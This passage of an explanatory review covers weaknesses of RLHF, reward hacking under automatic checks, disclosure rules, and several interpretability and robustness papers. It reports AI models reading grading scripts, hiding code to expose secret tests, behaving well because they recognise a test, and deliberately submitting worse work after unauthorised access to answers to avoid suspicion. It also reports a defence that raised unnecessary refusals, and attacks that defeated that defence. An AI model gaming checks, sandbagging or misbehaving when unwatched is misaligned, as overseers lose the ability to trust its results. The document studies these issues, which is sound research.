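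They label both problems tractable. However, the only remedy listed in the appendix for the feedback loop is "synchronous learning", which is much the same set-up that the main text gives as the loop's cause. The two problems are better understood as a trade-off that developers can manage but not eliminate.

### Rewards from automatic checks and AI judges

Reinforcement learning is now a standard stage in training language models, and the computing power spent on it is growing rapidly, according to Soubki and colleagues. Much of the reward no longer comes from people. It can come instead from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from another AI model.

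Automatic checks remove the human evaluator and usually the learned reward model. For tasks with checkable answers, most of the survey's problems with feedback and both joint-training problems therefore no longer apply. The six policy problems remain, and reward hacking does too, because a model can pass a test without doing the job. In some tests, Højmark and colleagues found o3 snapshots searching for or reading the grading script in up to a third of samples. They also cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests.

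Better checks would not necessarily solve this. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking with the example of a model that sees how to cheat on a test but decides not to because a grader would probably notice. The model behaves exactly as the developers wanted, so it will be rewarded when the result is checked.

Other parts of the survey apply to AI judges. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model uses a written list of principles to criticise and revise its own answers and to generate preference data. A reward model trained on these preferences can learn them incorrectly, just as it can with human preferences. AI judges don't get tired, but people still write the principles and most of the text that the judges are trained on. In three experiments cited in the survey,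 people disagreed with AI feedback in up to 10%, 22% and 46% of cases. Using an AI judge is also circular, because the judge has to be aligned before it can be used to align anything else.

### Layers of safeguards

Because RLHF has so many weaknesses, Casper and colleagues recommend combining several safeguards whose failures are uncorrelated. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous outputs and fail independently, only 0.1% of dangerous outputs get past all three, but 10% get through if the safeguards all miss the same ones. The options they suggest include AI assistance for evaluators, feedback on individual steps of reasoning, the use of human feedback during pretraining, outside evaluations, and research on interpretability and robustness.

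The authors admit that methods with uncorrelated failures may be hard to find, since many of RLHF's problems affect other methods too. For example, a reward-seeking model, which behaves well because it expects a grader to check, would do well both in training and in the safety tests meant to catch what training missed. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 recognised their set-up as a test and wrote the code that users would want. They picked the example by hand, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests that another behavioural test would add less protection than a method that examines the model's internal activity.

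### What developers should disclose

The survey lists eleven kinds of information that developers should disclose to the public or to auditors. The closest legal counterpart is Annex XI of the EU's AI Act, which lists the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep and give to regulators on request. An asterisk marks duties that apply only to models classed as posing systemic risk under the Act.

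| The survey's list | EU documentation rules |
|---|---|
| **Human feedback** | |
| Pretraining process and data | Training methods, type and origin of data, checks for bias |
| Selection and training of evaluators | No specific requirement |
| Choice of examples, protection from poisoning | Selection of data, checks for unsuitable sources |
| Type of feedback | Only as part of training methods |
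| Quality checks, agreement between evaluators | No specific requirement |
| **Reward model** | |
| Loss function, treatment of disagreement | Only in general terms: what the model is designed to optimise for |
| Evaluation results | No specific requirement |
| **Policy** | |
| Evaluation results, including risky abilities | Evaluation methods and results* |
| **Wider safety measures** | |
| Audits and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | Adversarial testing* |
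| Expected risks and failures | Methods for identifying limitations* |
| Plans to monitor and correct failures | Outside Annex XI: a duty to report serious incidents* |

The rules are strongest on data and on testing the finished model, but weakest on the people who judge its answers and on the reward model, where the survey found most of the problems it called fundamental.

The public learns more from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's run to 60 pages and contain much of its public safety work. Some recent cards from Anthropic give far more detail about the policy than the survey requested. As Højmark and colleagues report, the card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a monitor of the model's internal activity. The monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about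 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. The Claude Mythos card describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution to avoid suspicion. Those disclosures fall under policy evaluation and expected failures, while seven of the survey's eleven items concern the feedback and the reward model.

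When the survey came out, a reader asked online whether transparency mattered more for RLHF than for other safety methods, since the authors' reasons seemed to apply to all of them. The reply was that the main advantages of transparency were not unique to RLHF, but some of the details on the list were. That is a reasonable defence, but it also means the list has become dated as RLHF has. For a model trained on automatic checks, auditors would also want to know who wrote the tests and how models had cheated them.

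### Christiano's defence of RLHF

Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper that popularised the modern form of RLHF, defended the work in January 2023 as a "basic solution". He argued that it is hard to make progress on more difficult alignment problems without first putting basic solutions into practice. His examples of harder work were debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, and recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people evaluate tasks they could not judge alone.

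The survey quotes this defence, but when its authors announced the survey, they argued that RLHF had undergone a sort of "capabilities capture". They said RLHF had become more prominent for making models capable than for making them safe, instead of serving as a stepping stone to better alignment methods. The survey itself is milder and warns only that the successes of RLHF should not hide its limitations.

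Both views have some support. Constitutional AI reuses much of RLHF but has a model do part of the judging, which is the kind of next step that Christiano had in mind. Debate is also an active field. In 2025, Arb Research listed twelve works under using AI models to improve and align other models, and five of them have debate in their titles. But the same review estimates that more than 500 people, mostly in the teams that turn base models into products, work on adjusting models' outputs during and after training. This fits the authors' charge that the basic solution became the main focus of work. Christiano's defence depends on whether the harder research would have got further without RLHF, which the estimate doesn't settle.

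## Four papers on looking inside networks and making them robust

Between 2022 and 2024, people from the two student groups co-wrote four papers on interpretability and robustness. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a network arrives at its outputs, and robustness researchers try to keep it behaving well when someone wants it to fail. The survey recommends both among the extra safeguards to use alongside RLHF.

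Activations are the numbers that the parts of a network produce as it processes an input. An attention head is a part of a language model that brings information from earlier words to the word the model is working on, while an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes the information at one word. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a task. An adversarial input is one designed to make a model fail.

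### Pasting one photograph into another

Small changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, but the changes usually look like noise, so they reveal little about what the network has wrongly learned. In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) looked for failures that a person could describe in a few words. For example, pasting a cat into a photo of an envelope tends to make the classifier they studied label the photo a carton.

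Earlier researchers had found such attacks by hand. The new method, SNAFUE, automates the search, starting with artificial patches. For each attack, an image generator makes ten patches, and training adjusts them until they make photos of envelopes look like cartons to the classifier. SNAFUE then runs these patches and roughly a quarter of a million natural images through the classifier, and compares their activations near the end of the network. For two images with activations u and v, the measure is:

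cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

This is 1 if the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. SNAFUE takes the 300 natural images most similar to any artificial patch, skipping those for which "carton" is already among the classifier's top ten guesses. It pastes each natural image at random positions into 50 photos of envelopes and keeps the ten natural images that most increase the classifier's confidence in "carton".

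The classifier had been trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 classes. SNAFUE reproduced all nine successful ImageNet attacks that the team knew of. The team then attacked each class five times, aiming at the classes that the network most often confused it with. Most of the 50,000 natural patches this produced were weak, and only 6.9% worked at least half the time. Pieces of real photos from the target class did better, at 10.4%, but they had an advantage, because a piece of a carton should make a classifier answer "carton", and SNAFUE deliberately avoids such images.

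The successful ones exposed different kinds of error. Adding a young child made the classifier mistake a tandem bicycle for a tricycle, which the team attributes to bias in the training photos. It also associated black-and-white birds with killer whales, and red or orange cars with fiddler crabs. Those mistakes seem to come from how the network represents images.

SNAFUE did much worse when the two classes had little in common. The team was concerned that a car's vision system might miss a pedestrian, so they tried to make the network mistake clothing for traffic lights, fire engines and similar objects. Only one of 1,000 natural patches worked at least half the time. The method is therefore better at explaining confusions a network is already prone to than at finding the unexpected ones that might matter most on a road.

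Zero G Talent lists a best-paper award for Hariharan, presumably for this paper, at a 2022 machine learning safety workshop at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In a separate test, people used nine tools to look for flaws that researchers had planted in a network, and SNAFUE was one of the two most helpful. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) continued this work and found the same difficulty with dissimilar classes.

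### Finding the parts that fetch a number

If x = 52 and y = 31, a language model has to retrieve the 52 before it can compute x + y. In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) looked for the parts of LLaMA-13B, a 40-layer model, that retrieve such values.

Davies and colleagues built on activation patching, in which researchers run a model on two inputs, copy the activations of one part from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. Researchers usually pick the part first. Davies and colleagues instead wrote down how the output should change if the copied part fetches x, then used a search to find the parts that met these requirements, which they called desiderata.

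One requirement is that the answer should change with x. If the activations come from a run in which x is 14, the answer should change from 83 to 45. The other is that the answer should not depend on the operation in the run that supplies the activations. If that run asks for x − y, the answer should stay at 83, because x is 52 in both runs.

The search gives each of the model's 1,640 attention heads and MLPs a weight w between 0 and 1. Each part then passes on a mixture of its own activation, v, and the one from the other run, v_a:

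w·v + (1 − w)·v_a

Training adjusts all the weights together to meet both requirements, and a penalty keeps the number of swapped parts small. At the end, the search rounds every weight to 0 or 1, so it either swaps a part completely or leaves it alone.

Only nine attention heads and one MLP remained. The team tested them on new problems, checking just the first digit of each answer. With these parts swapped, the model gave the answer for the other value of x 84% of the time, compared with 18% by coincidence when nothing was swapped. When only the operation differed, it gave the original answer 82% of the time, compared with 91% for the untouched model. The results also held for multiplication (84% and 91%), although the search had used only addition and subtraction.

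The requirement about operations was essential. Without it, the search picked ten MLPs, most of them late in the model, and the answer stayed the same only 11% of the time when the operation changed. Those MLPs probably carry the finished result, which also changes with x. A search based only on what affects the answer can therefore find the wrong parts.

The main limitation is that the search covered only what each part contributes at the last word of the prompt. It could find where the value of x arrives, but not how the model had connected 52 with x. Davies and colleagues described the project as ongoing and had not yet compared their method with others.

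Automated searches of this kind are now common. *CircuitKIT* (2026) combines thirteen of them in one software library, along with six ways of checking the results. Researchers have become more careful about what they conclude from the circuits they find. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) applied a different search to models copying text, and found structurally different circuits for inputs in different frequency bands. But connections that seemed specific to one band worked nearly as well in others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the accuracy. The ten parts in LLaMA-13B may likewise be one of several sets that would pass the same tests.

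*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) studied variable binding again, this time in three smaller models that had to remember which of two people lived in which city. In OLMo and OLMoE, heads that attend to the preceding word mattered most. In Pythia, the five heads that stood out in the search attended to the right and wrong cities almost equally, and their main role had little to do with either. However, Pythia named the right city only 49% of the time, so it may not have had much of a circuit for this task.

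### Cutting connections to remove a behaviour

If researchers can find the circuit behind a behaviour, meaning the parts of the network that produce it, they might be able to remove the behaviour by switching something off. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) tried this in *Circuit Breaking* on GPT-2 Small, an early language model that readily continues offensive text. Researchers can remove a behaviour without mapping its whole circuit if they find a few connections that the circuit can't work without.

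The team described the model as a network of 158 nodes (its attention heads and MLPs, plus the input and output) with 11,611 connections between them. They then searched for connections to cut, a form of ablation, by minimising:

loss on ordinary text − α × loss on toxic text + λ × number of cuts

Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next word. The search therefore looks for a few cuts that make the model worse at predicting toxic text but no worse at predicting other text. As in the work on variable binding, every connection starts with an adjustable weight, which the search eventually rounds to either keep or cut the connection. The penalty on cuts grows during training, so the search first finds cuts that work and then tries to use fewer. The ordinary text came from web pages and the toxic text from 4chan, an online forum.

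The team cut connections by replacing their signals with either zero or their average value. With zero, the search selected 12 connections to cut, about 0.1% of the total, and with the average it selected 84. The team compared both methods with joint fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights directly to pursue the same goal, and with task arithmetic, which trains a copy of the model to be more toxic and then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original.

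| Version of GPT-2 | Toxicity of its text (0 to 1) | Loss on toxic text | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after a toxic passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 4.954 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 connections cut | 0.328 | 5.027 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 connections cut | 0.280 | 4.895 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.351 | 5.357 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 0.009 | 11.817 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

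The 12 cuts reduced toxicity by 28% while barely worsening the model's performance on other text. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated toxicity but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text that followed something toxic. Such a model might respond incoherently to a user who swears.

Li and colleagues also report a larger drop, from 0.944 to 0.567, on prompts where the original model's output scored above 0.9. Some of this drop is probably a selection effect, because they picked those prompts for their extreme scores and almost any change to the model's text would have lowered those scores.

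A more basic problem is that the cuts barely met Li and colleagues' definition of removing a behaviour, which is making the model bad at predicting examples of it. Loss on toxic text rose slightly with 12 cuts and fell with 84. The edited models wrote less toxic text but could predict it about as well as before. Li and colleagues also write that the 12 cuts beat task arithmetic on every measure, but in their figures task arithmetic raised the loss on toxic text more.

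A smaller experiment met the definition better. The team used 30 examples of a handwritten "3" to choose 400 of the roughly 38,000 connections in a simple digit classifier to cut. Cutting them lowered its accuracy on new 3s from nearly perfect to 21%, about what guessing would give, but lowered its accuracy on other digits only from 99% to 97%.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that replacing a signal with zero or its average can put a model into states it would never normally reach. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices involved in any ablation, including what value to substitute, which researchers had combined in many ways. The gap between 12 and 84 cuts may partly reflect one of these choices, although Li's team also used a slightly different α for each search.

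### Redirecting harmful states

A year later, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) used a different method in a paper with almost the same name, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They retrain the model instead of cutting connections, so that its activations shift to a useless state when it begins to produce harmful text, much as an electrical circuit breaker trips when the current is dangerous. They cite Li, Davies and Nadeau's paper as an example of earlier attempts to remove harmful circuits that "have proven insufficient", but they compare their own method only with other defences.

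They asked whether a model could withstand attacks that its developers had not foreseen. Standard safety training teaches a model to refuse but leaves the harmful ability intact, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can still use it. Another 2024 paper, co-written by AISST member Ekdeep Singh Lubana, helps explain this. According to the AI Safety Student Team, the paper found that safety training often moves unsafe requests into internal states that the rest of the model does not use, and that many attacks succeed because they produce activations similar to those of safe requests.

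Zou and colleagues therefore work on the states that produce harmful answers, whatever request led to them. They use two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, often without the requests that prompted them, because a well-trained model would simply refuse the request and never enter the states they want to change. The other contains ordinary conversations and appropriate refusals. They freeze the original model and train small additions to a copy, comparing the activations of the two, a and b, on the same text. On harmful text, the penalty is:

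max(0, cos(a, b))

SNAFUE uses the same measure to compare images. The penalty reaches zero when the copy's activations are at right angles to the original's, so the copy is no longer in the state from which the original would have continued its harmful answer. On ordinary text, the penalty is the distance ‖a − b‖, which keeps the copy close to the original. Training starts with all the weight on the harmful-text penalty and gradually shifts weight to the ordinary-text penalty until both count equally.

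The team tested two small open models on plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. On average, Mistral-7B complied 76.7% of the time before the change and 9.8% after it. For Llama-3-8B, the figure fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. A version of Mistral trained earlier against one particular attack still complied 31.7% of the time and lost far more of its general ability. The most successful single attack on the changed Mistral still worked 23% of the time.

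The method also cut Llama-3's harmful calls to outside tools by over 80% and helped a model that reads images resist most manipulated pictures.

General test scores fell by less than 1%, but the modified Llama-3 refused more harmless requests, with unnecessary refusals rising from 2.2% to 6.2% on a sample of real conversations. The method generalised better to new attacks than to new kinds of harm. When the team trained on one category of harmful text and tested on another, the result depended largely on how similar the categories were. Developers would still have to anticipate what a model should never produce, even if not every way someone might ask for it. The tests covered only single exchanges.

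In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) later defeated the defence every time in a test that assumes direct access to the model, and concluded that the original claims may overstate its robustness.

Zou and colleagues also tested small classifiers that read the model's activations and stopped the answer when they flagged it as harmful. Across five kinds of test, Mistral complied 14.3% of the time when protected by the better of two such monitors, compared with 11.2% with rerouting. The attackers did not know about the monitor, so this comparison probably overstates how well monitoring works. But monitoring leaves the model unchanged, and developers could use both methods.

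The AI Safety Student Team (AISST) wrote in 2024 that the paper had led to several related projects. One of them aims to make the safeguards in openly available models survive attempts to remove them by retraining. Rowan Wang, the AISST member among the paper's ten authors, also worked on that project.

### Who did the work

The four papers are connected to HAIST, MAIA and CBAI through people. None of the papers acknowledges these organizations by name, and CBAI had not yet been announced when the copy/paste paper appeared in November 2022.

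| Paper | Authors with known ties | Where the authors worked | Thanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues, copy/paste attacks | Stephen Casper (HAIST), Kaivalya Hariharan (MAIA) | MIT | Three individuals and two funders |
| Davies and colleagues, variable binding | Xander Davies and Max Nadeau (HAIST) | Harvard, Northeastern and MIT | Samuel Marks and Oam Patel, and funders |
| Li and colleagues, cutting connections | Davies and Nadeau (HAIST) | Harvard | No acknowledgements |
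| Zou and colleagues, redirecting states | Rowan Wang (AISST) | Gray Swan AI, Carnegie Mellon and the Center for AI Safety | Five individuals, including Davies and Casper |

The two 2023 papers have the closest links to the student groups. HAIST's founder and its deputy director were main authors of both, and the people they thank in the variable binding paper had run HAIST and MAIA programmes. One of these papers may come from the project that The Harvard Crimson described in 2023 as locating the components behind a specific behaviour. The circuit breakers paper has the weakest link, because one student contributed to a project that other organisations ran.

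### Work since 2025

Papers from 2025 or 2026 that thank either group or CBAI by name are hard to find. The conference papers by CBAI's first fellows went to NeurIPS and ICLR, another major conference, according to CBAI's *Apply Now CBAI Spring Research Fellowship in AI Safety*, which does not name the papers. Some fellows also presented reports to policymakers in Washington, and others joined Goodfire, an interpretability company, or started their own research group.

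The Algorithmic Alignment Group, the MIT laboratory behind the copy/paste paper, lists several of Casper's 2025 papers. One, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, catalogues open problems as the survey did, but for models that anyone can download. Others deal with deepfake videos and with unreliable tests of models' cultural values. Casper is a former HAIST member, but nothing else connects these papers to the student groups.

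The most recent interpretability work linked to AISST is a study of subliminal learning in Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025). A team of four, including an AISST organiser, produced it for the university's AI safety course. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a hidden trait from another model's output even when that output seems unrelated to the trait. For example, a model trained on lists of numbers generated by a model with a preference for owls may develop the same preference.

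The students reproduced the effect and traced it to MLPs in the early layers. The effect was fragile, and in versions that used only prompts, it depended heavily on how the numbers were written. Existing tools for steering a model's activations did not reliably prevent it. If that holds for larger models, developers who train one model on another's output could pass on traits that they can't reliably stop by reading the data or steering the model.
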